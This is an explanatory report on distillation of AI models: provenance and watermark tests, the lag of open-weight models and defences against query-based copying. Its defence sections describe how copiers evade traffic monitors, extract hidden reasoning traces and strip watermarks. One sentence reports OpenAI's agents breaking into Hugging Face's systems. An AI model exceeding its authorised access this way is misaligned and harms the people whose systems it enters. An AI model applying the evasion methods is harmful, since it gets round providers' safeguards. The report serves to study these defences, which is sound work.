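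The test of R1 used an older and much smaller DeepSeek model for comparison, and it ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top of the possible teachers. Another test used a quirk of o1, which often writes unusual characters where most models use plain ones. It measured how much harder o1's text became for a model to predict when codes replaced those characters. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students trained on o1's outputs for the study, and 0.94 for R1.

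A difference more than ten times that of known students could mean heavy use of o1's text, but much else changed between the older DeepSeek model and R1, and some of those changes probably contributed. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers included as a model unlikely to have learned from o1, also showed a difference, of 0.037. The probability of that arising by chance was about one in 20 billion. Such a small probability rules out sampling noise but not causes other than distillation.

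Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they can't support definite conclusions. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek of copying, and OpenAI helped fund the work. Both suspected copies date from early 2025, so the results don't bear on Anthropic's claims about Qwen 3.7 or the other models that companies trained during the campaigns of 2026.

### Tests for shared weights

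Provenance testing sometimes also means checking whether a developer made one model by altering another's weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it descends from that parent.

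They tried the test on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the positive results were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. But with only four controls chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct.

The test works because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour in place. A Qwen model trained on Claude's answers has none of Claude's weights, so Nikolić and colleagues offer no evidence that their test would detect it. The test could still help by identifying the base model that a copier started from, which is needed for the comparison with an earlier version. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, needs the original model's logits and assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it.

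### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make later detection easier by marking its model's text. Kirchenbauer and others described a common scheme in 2023. Before each new token, a function uses the last few tokens and a secret key to pick a random part of the vocabulary, often called the green list. The system then slightly raises the logits of the tokens on that list. The list changes with the context, so no word appears unusually often to readers. Someone with the key can reconstruct the list for each position and count how many of the text's tokens were on it.

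Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary and the key holder checks 10,000 tokens from a suspect model. If the suspect never learned from the marked text, about 5,000 should be on the lists, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious formula, *p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²), where *n* is the number of tokens, *g* the observed share and *γ* the expected one. Here it gives e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million.

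Both calculations assume that the tokens are independent. If the suspect repeats a stock phrase 100 times, one coincidence counts 100 times. Testers therefore count each combination of context and token only once.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a language model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable part of the watermark's bias. Others had already found a similar effect in image classifiers. The team had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. The watermark multiplied a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 20.

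Running the ordinary watermark detector on the student's text worked poorly, because the student inherits the bias only in contexts like those it saw in training. Sander and colleagues instead fed watermarked text from the teacher into the student and checked which token the student would choose at each point. This recreates those contexts but requires the student's weights. With only 5% of the training text watermarked, the probability of the result arising by chance was below one in 100,000.

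The test is far stronger if the provider has kept the answers it sent to the suspect. When a tenth of the saved answers had gone into the student's training, the probability fell below 10⁻³⁰. Anthropic's logs of suspicious accounts would help with this test only if Anthropic had watermarked the answers when it sent them.

Watermark tests are more reliable than the comparison with an earlier version. The provider picks the key at random, so an unrelated model should not favour the tokens on the key's lists, however similar its style or subject. A very small probability is therefore stronger evidence here than it is for o1's unusual characters.

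A copier can try to remove the mark. Rawat and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pan and others showing that later training can often weaken or remove it. Rewriting the teacher's answers with another model should also weaken it, because rewriting changes both the tokens and their contexts. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their own method would identify after such rewriting. This matters in practice because Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude clean up reasoning that Z.ai had collected earlier.

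Making the watermark stronger makes it easier to inherit but distorts the teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues try to get more inheritance from the same distortion. They use a stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy model, and change the teacher's logit for token *t* in proportion to

Δ(*t*) = *q*(*t*) · (*G*(*t*) − *L*),

where *q*(*t*) is the probability the proxy gives the token, *G*(*t*) is 1 if the token is on the green list and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for the list. Say the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the list contains the first and last. Then *L* is 0.7 and the changes are +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. The older scheme would raise the first and last equally. The new one puts most of the increase on the token a student is likely to produce anyway, where training has more effect.

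In tests on school mathematics, this lowered the typical *p*-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. The improvement is large, but 0.01 is still poor evidence for a public accusation. Someone who tested 100 unrelated models would expect about one *p*-value that low by chance.

An outsider also can't check a watermark claim without the key, and the company that holds the key is usually the accuser. An independent auditor could run the test for both sides, provided the company had committed to a key before seeing the suspect model.

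### Evidence of use and evidence of gain

Even a perfect watermark test shows only that some of the teacher's text reached the student's training data, not who collected it. The developer might have queried the teacher, bought transcripts from a reseller or downloaded conversations that users had posted, as Gudibande's team did with ChatGPT.

Tracing a student model to its teacher also does not show that the teacher's text made the student more capable. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, the student trained entirely on watermarked text averaged 15.7% on four tests, the same as before training, although its MMLU score rose from 28.4% to 31.0%. Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher equally well whether the student had improved a lot or a little. One small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 32.6% to 34.0% after training on Llama's answers, and a larger one's rose from 39.8% to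 53.4% after training on gpt-oss-120b's.

A student model can also improve without carrying a clear trace of its teacher. When the researchers had Llama answer in an unusual format, they could identify it as the teacher of only two of four students, though all four had improved on at least one mathematics test. They could identify it for three when they gave the candidate teachers a few examples of the student's style.

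Proving that a teacher supplied a capability would require retraining the model without the teacher's text, and only the developer has the data to do that. An outsider with the earlier version's weights could at best train one copy on the suspected teacher's answers and another on answers from other sources, then compare each copy's gains with the released model's. This would show that the teacher could have produced the improvement, but the developer might still have achieved it another way.

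## Measurements of how far and how fast capabilities spread

Capabilities spread even when nobody copies, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a short formula. A developer that spends *i* dollars on computing power gets a model with performance

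*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ turns dollars into calculations and *f*ₐ turns calculations into performance. The first function improves when chips get cheaper, and the second improves when researchers find training methods that need fewer calculations. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet. By 2021 it cost $5.

Falling costs have two effects in this framework. The access effect is that more people can afford a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the developers who are already ahead, gets a better model for the same money.

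The falling cost of matching GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how fast capabilities spread. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs always fell tenfold in two years, a capability that costs a leading developer $100 million today would cost a smaller company $10 million in two years and a university group $1 million in four. After two years, though, the leader's $100 million would buy a model that would cost $1 billion today. If all their budgets stayed the same, the company would remain two years behind the leader and the university group four.

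The lag between leading developers and everyone else grows when the leaders raise their spending, as with GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. The lag shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by spending more, and everyone else catches up.

Copying a model through queries gives a follower more performance for its money without helping the leader. It resembles the access effect without the performance effect, so it should shorten the follower's lag, whereas cheaper training alone does not change it. Published weights help the people who download them even more, because they pay nothing for training.

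### From two years to a few months

The first open-weight model as large as GPT-3 appeared almost two years after GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, dates GPT-3 to May 2020 and Meta's OPT-175B to May 2022. A second open-weight model of that size, BLOOM, followed in July 2022.

Outsiders got a model the size of GPT-3 because Meta, a rich company, paid to train OPT and published it under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Falling costs explain little of this, since by Epoch's estimates Meta used about 40% more calculations for OPT than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

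The interval has since become much shorter. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a private benchmark, and finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. The four-month gap measures how soon a capable open reasoning model arrived, which is a looser standard than matching o1-preview.

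### The current lag and how researchers measure it

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the most capable open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day.

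The word "significantly" has a large effect on the measured lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resamples its data many times, recalculates both scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch requires the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

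Epoch AI also reports that open models trailed by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so 8 points correspond to roughly seven months of progress. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, and OpenAI released it more than eight months later. A lag of four months is therefore near the low end of what these data support.

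Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for two other reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the index omits them. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through third-party services, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score.

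CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a clear example of the first problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Scores on some of the public tests have also reached the kind of ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test could hardly have shown a gap.

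#### Cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lag only for cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's first kind of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second kind was a simulated attack on a network. One such attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was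 seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than AISI's headline range.

AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them. It also cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that jumped ahead in April 2026.

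Later measurements are near the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that puts GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, six to seven months behind. It also lists a September test of spatial reasoning, based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

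| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks, average | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average | 4, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general tests | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
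| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 for GLM-5.2, over 7 for V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Spatial reasoning | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 |

These figures measure the lag in different ways. AISI, CAISI and yaroslavvb compare release dates, so they measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. Epoch's averages also include the days before the next open release, and the lag grows by a day on each of them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023. This is longer than Epoch's three months for much the same period, partly because many of the best open models in those years were American.

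A steady trend is also hard to find. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Washington think tank SCSP estimated from an ECI chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Its latest comparison, between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, puts the gap at 5 points. The gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again when American companies release the next generation.

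AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios treats the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink, since the model rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But K3 fell far short of them in the British and American cyber tests, so its release is little evidence against Amodei's estimate.

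### What copying costs

A copier's bill for queries is the number of exchanges multiplied by the tokens in each and the price per token. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If each produced 1,000 tokens of output, at an assumed $25 per million, the total is

151,000,000 × 1,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 ≈ $3.8 million.

The weakest part of this estimate is the length of an answer, which can range from a short grade to a reasoning trace of tens of thousands of tokens. Copiers also pay for input, which can make up most of the cost of a programming task because the software resends the whole history at each step. As a check, AISI's runs of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 each at advertised prices, or $0.85 per million tokens of all kinds. This is far below $25, probably because most of those tokens were repeated input, for which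 providers charge much less.

| Assumption for 151 million exchanges | Cost |
|---|---|
| 300 output tokens each, at $25 per million | $1.1 million |
| 1,000 output tokens each, at half price | $1.9 million |
| 1,000 output tokens each, at $25 per million | $3.8 million |
| 50,000 tokens of all kinds each, at AISI's average of $0.85 per million | $6.4 million |
| 10,000 output tokens each, at $25 per million | $38 million |

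The bill is probably between $1 million and $40 million, though resellers' prices could raise or lower it. Smaller campaigns cost far less. Under the same assumptions as the $3.8 million estimate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost $3,750.

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, cites Epoch data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Alibaba's estimated bill is about 1/4,700 of that. The ratio overstates how much copying saves, because the $18 billion paid for many models and much failed research, while the copier gets help with a few skills and must still build its own model.

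The cost of a single training run is a fairer comparison. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5 and that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. If a rented processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour, those runs would cost about $12 million and $20 million. Spending $3.8 million on queries would add between a fifth and a third to those costs. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the queries would cost more than the training run.

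So copying on Alibaba's scale is a real expense for a developer of this kind, but one it can easily afford if the answers save it months of work. How much work they save is unclear. Anthropic says Alibaba's staff also used Claude for ordinary engineering, which a company would pay for whether or not it was training on the answers.

### Who can use the results

Some models with published weights need hardware that companies, universities and governments can afford but most individuals can't. Stored at one byte each, the parameters of DeepSeek's R1 take up 671 gigabytes, so the weights alone need nine Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors newer than the H100.

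Most people can instead use such a model through a hosted service. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, with monthly plans from $12.60. AISI estimated that the network attack that cost $85 with a Claude model cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the short tasks that both models always solved. Hosted services spread capability more widely than the weights do, but a host can monitor its customers and refuse requests. A customer whom one service turns away can try another, because anyone may host an open-weight model.

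Small models spread furthest because more people can run them on their own computers. A model with 32 billion parameters, like the larger students in DeepSeek's experiment, fits into 16 gigabytes if each weight takes half a byte, and good gaming computers have that much graphics memory. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Distillation matters most to ordinary users at this size, because it moves selected skills into a model they can run. Chinese industrial policy has the same aim, and the Khaleej Times reports that Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged methods that need less computing power.

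#### Adoption

Download counts are a poor measure of adoption, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while an automated test may download it thousands of times without anyone using it. Reports from businesses are less precise but more informative about use. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios in July 2026 that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading closed models were too expensive. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the change is recent, because nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

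Open-weight models also spread capability when developers use their outputs to train other models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's skill could have reached an American competitor through a Chinese one. Nobody has traced a particular skill along that whole path.

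#### Military use and cyberattacks

The best-documented uses that worry American officials are military. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, which found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Wildeford and Bearman cite a February 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis reporting that Russian military developers adapt Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on machines cut off from the internet, where no provider could see or stop their use. These cases show that militaries want the models, but not that the models' useful capabilities came from American ones.

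Criminal use is harder to count because nobody logs what a model does on a private machine, but experiments give some idea of what it could do. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal group could easily afford that, and so could a company testing its own defences.

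Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Pilz and colleagues expected how much models help defenders to vary by field. Defenders with a better model may find software flaws before attackers do, but a better protein model may not produce a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

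### How much of the short lag comes from copying?

The US official who spoke to Reuters called copying the main reason for the short lag, while the people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

The best indirect evidence for a large effect is the difference in computing used for training. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many calculations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. At that rate, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Moonshot was faster, and Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that distillation may partly explain why.

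But several other things could have helped. Methods for training language models may have improved faster than those for image recognition, and Moonshot could read what other companies had published about reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that companies with the most computing power have made many of the notable discoveries, including reasoning models. Once a discovery is public, a follower can reproduce it without repeating the failed experiments, which saves a great deal of computing even if the follower never queries the leader's model. Epoch also labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

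Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people overstate the effect of copying. He agrees that a strong model's answers give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but doubts that losing access to them would slow Chinese developers much. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, but call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". Another model's answers can interact badly with a developer's own training data, so adding them doesn't always improve the new model.

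A short lag doesn't show how much copying contributed, because independent work can produce one too. A copier has to wait for the closed model to appear, then collect its answers, train and publish, while a developer that reproduces a published idea has to wait for the idea, then train and publish. Either may end up four months behind. To measure copying's contribution, we would need to know whether the lag without it would have been five months or fifteen.

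Open-weight models have also advanced at companies that nobody has accused of these campaigns, which provides a partial comparison. Models from the French company Mistral rose from 111.4 on Epoch's index in September 2023 to 121.2 in April 2024. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 119.5 in June 2024, compared with 113.1 for a Meta model from the previous summer that had nearly eight times as many parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025, almost the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2, released a month earlier.

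So open models can improve quickly without unauthorised copying. They may still need to learn from a larger model, since Google and OpenAI can train small models on the answers of their own large ones. Some of the accused companies have also done better than those not accused. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.8, 5 points above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, after about the same amount of computing. Copying could explain the difference, but so could a larger model, better data or chance, since the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

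The timing gives little support to the official's view. Open models were only three months behind on Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, before the largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported. The average lag rose slightly in early 2026, and the October cyber figure is no lower than AISI's in July. If more copying always shortened the lag, these numbers should have fallen. They might have risen further without the copying, though, because closed models were also improving quickly.

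The facts about GLM-5.3 fit both accounts. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after a model's general training on text. A developer would use a teacher's answers at that stage, and Anthropic says Z.ai was collecting and cleaning such answers in the weeks before the release. But post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which Z.ai could have done with its own tasks.

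Part of the disagreement comes from treating the causes as shares of a total. For example, a model might score 40 on a test, 50 with better engineering alone, 45 with a teacher's answers alone, and 70 with both. Removing the teacher's answers would then eliminate 20 of the 30 points gained, while removing the engineering would eliminate 25. Both calculations are correct, but someone looking only at the first could call copying the main reason for the gain, and someone looking only at the second could say the same of engineering.

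It will become harder to say who copied whom. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely more on strong open-weight models as teachers, so they would not need Claude or GPT. A new model's skill could then come from an open teacher that learned partly from a closed one, and the closed model's provider would have no record in its logs of the open teacher training the new model.

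The most informative evidence would come from blocking the copiers' access to the models and measuring how their lag changes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with their own data. If that is right, Moonshot should fall behind Alibaba after an effective block. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, both should fall further behind the American companies and stay there.

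## Tests of defences against copying

A provider can defend a model by verifying who its customers are, watching their traffic for signs of copying, returning less information, or changing its answers so that they make poor training data. Researchers have run controlled tests of many such defences, but evidence about commercial services comes mainly from the providers. Each defence also reduces something honest customers value, such as privacy, speed, useful features or accuracy.

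### Verifying customers

An identity check works only if the person who passes it also uses the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI want stronger checks, according to Help Net Security, but the companies accused of copying Claude mostly reached it through resellers. A reseller can pass a check under its own name and then serve a copier. SecurityBrief New Zealand, citing Anthropic's description of these networks, reports that when the provider closes some of a reseller's accounts, others take over.

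Anthropic says it now bans some accounts less than two hours after an operation begins, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account sent up to 860 exchanges a day, or about 72 in two hours. If every account had lasted only two hours, Alibaba would have needed more than 40,000 new accounts a day to sustain its peak of nearly 3 million daily exchanges. At the same rate per account, about 820 accounts would have been enough to collect the 59,000 traces from which the s1 team chose its training examples. Fast bans therefore work better against bulk collection than against a copier with a short list of good questions.

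Secret checks can also damage customers' trust. In March 2026 Anthropic secretly began looking for Chinese time zones, proxies and domains linked to Chinese AI companies, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. It withdrew the checks after a researcher discovered them and critics objected. Such signs are also weak evidence, since many ordinary businesses use proxies and a traveller's laptop may still be set to Chinese time.

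### Monitoring traffic

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early monitoring system for image classifiers. For each new image, the system finds the customer's most similar earlier image in the same class and records the distance between the two. Its designers assumed that an ordinary customer's distances would form a bell curve. A copier who makes queries by shifting earlier images a fixed step, as Papernot's team did, produces many nearly identical distances. The system raises an alarm when the distances differ too much from a bell curve.

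The designers also measured how many extra queries a copier would need to evade the system. On a traffic-sign classifier, a copier with 6,680 useful queries had to add 41,160 useless ones to restore the curve, which raised the total to about seven times the original number.

Other copying methods evade PRADA without extra queries. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting Knockoff Nets, which uses ordinary photographs as queries. In a test described in *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial images. *ES Attack* also describes PRADA as too slow for a commercial service, because every customer would have to wait for the check.

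A copier can also defeat this kind of monitoring by spreading queries over many accounts. If 100 accounts share the 6,680 queries, each sends about 67. The earlier image that a query was made from will usually be in another account's history, so the system won't measure the suspicious distance between the two.

Language models are harder to monitor because a copier's requests can look like a customer's. In Anthropic's June count, Alibaba's accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy office worker might send. A provider therefore has to find links between accounts, and KultureGeek mentions similar wording, payment methods and timing. The signs Help Net Security lists from the September advisory include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Honest companies with automated systems may show some of these signs too.

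Copiers also divide their requests among several providers, so the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies share what they find. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also argues for defences that examine groups of related queries. These could also catch a copier who uses a model only to grade answers and doesn't need its reasoning. In September, the researchers concluded from public reports that providers could probably recognise campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic's claim about two-hour bans suggests that the company has become faster. However, Karchmer's proof shows that watching queries can't stop every copier, at least for small models.

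### Returning less information

A provider of a classifier can round its probabilities or return only the highest ones. *ES Attack* reports how accurate the copies were under each defence:

| Images | No defence | Rounded probabilities | Only the highest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
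| Handwritten digits | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding gave almost no protection. Hiding the lower probabilities reduced the copy's accuracy by 11 points on the photographs but didn't help on handwriting. The digit copies improved under both defences, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs. Honest customers also lose information they may need, such as whether the model's second choice was nearly as likely as its first.

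#### Hidden reasoning

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models show in place of their reasoning traces. Such summaries looked like a strong defence in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

Javaheri and colleagues found that the disadvantage of learning from summaries can disappear if the copier then uses reinforcement learning. They used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare summaries with full traces. One 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from the full traces, and another from traces that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second student did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the two did about equally well on the harder mathematics tests, and both beat a student trained by reinforcement learning alone.

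The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They also tried Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces for comparison.

A small gain from distillation can matter because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Suppose a student attempts each problem 64 times. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 6%. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 50, the chance is about 73%. The student would still fail almost every question on an ordinary test, but it would produce at least one correct answer to reward on most problems during reinforcement learning.

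These experiments used small student models and only mathematics, so summaries might not be equally useful for training a leading model. But the results show that a test of a defence can be misleading if it stops right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that providers can solve the problem by removing more information. A researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier, so leaving them out makes the product worse for both.

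In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from several providers. Willison (2026) writes in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the same attacks stopped working after the researchers told the providers, who acknowledged the report. With a variant of the attack, Javaheri's team could still obtain full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but not from Gemini. The team disclosed its results to all three companies.

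#### Anthropic's October measures

On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek describes three kinds of measure:

- Anthropic limits where customers can use a reasoning trace and which earlier parts of a conversation they can change. The limit on changes applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for API accounts created since 31 August.
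- Two classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic reports that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use.
- Anthropic links related accounts and bans them. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that it also caps usage and charges for blocked queries.

Honest customers bear some of the burden. Developers have to change any software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic offers a temporary workaround but warns that it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Since 24 September, customers may also have to pay for requests that a classifier wrongly blocks. Anthropic says it has given up revenue from trillions of tokens.

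No independent auditor has confirmed the reduction. Anthropic can measure only what happens on its own service, and its count may miss copying it doesn't recognise. The copying that remains could also be useful to a copier. A 99% cut in a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges, and a 90% cut would leave 15 million.

Copiers can also train on Claude's summaries and answers, or go to another provider, as Z.ai reportedly did when Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it.

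### Answers that make poor training data

A provider can return misleading information instead of withholding information. Orekondy and colleagues, who made the Knockoff Nets copies, proposed a defence of this kind for classifiers in 2020. It changes the classifier's output probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

Suppose the target's true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the copy currently gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Training changes the copy's logits in proportion to the target's probabilities minus the copy's, (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which moves the copy towards the target. If the provider returns (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) instead, the change becomes (+0.05, −0.25, +0.20). The first class still has the highest returned probability, but training now mainly raises the copy's logit for the third class, which has the lowest true probability.

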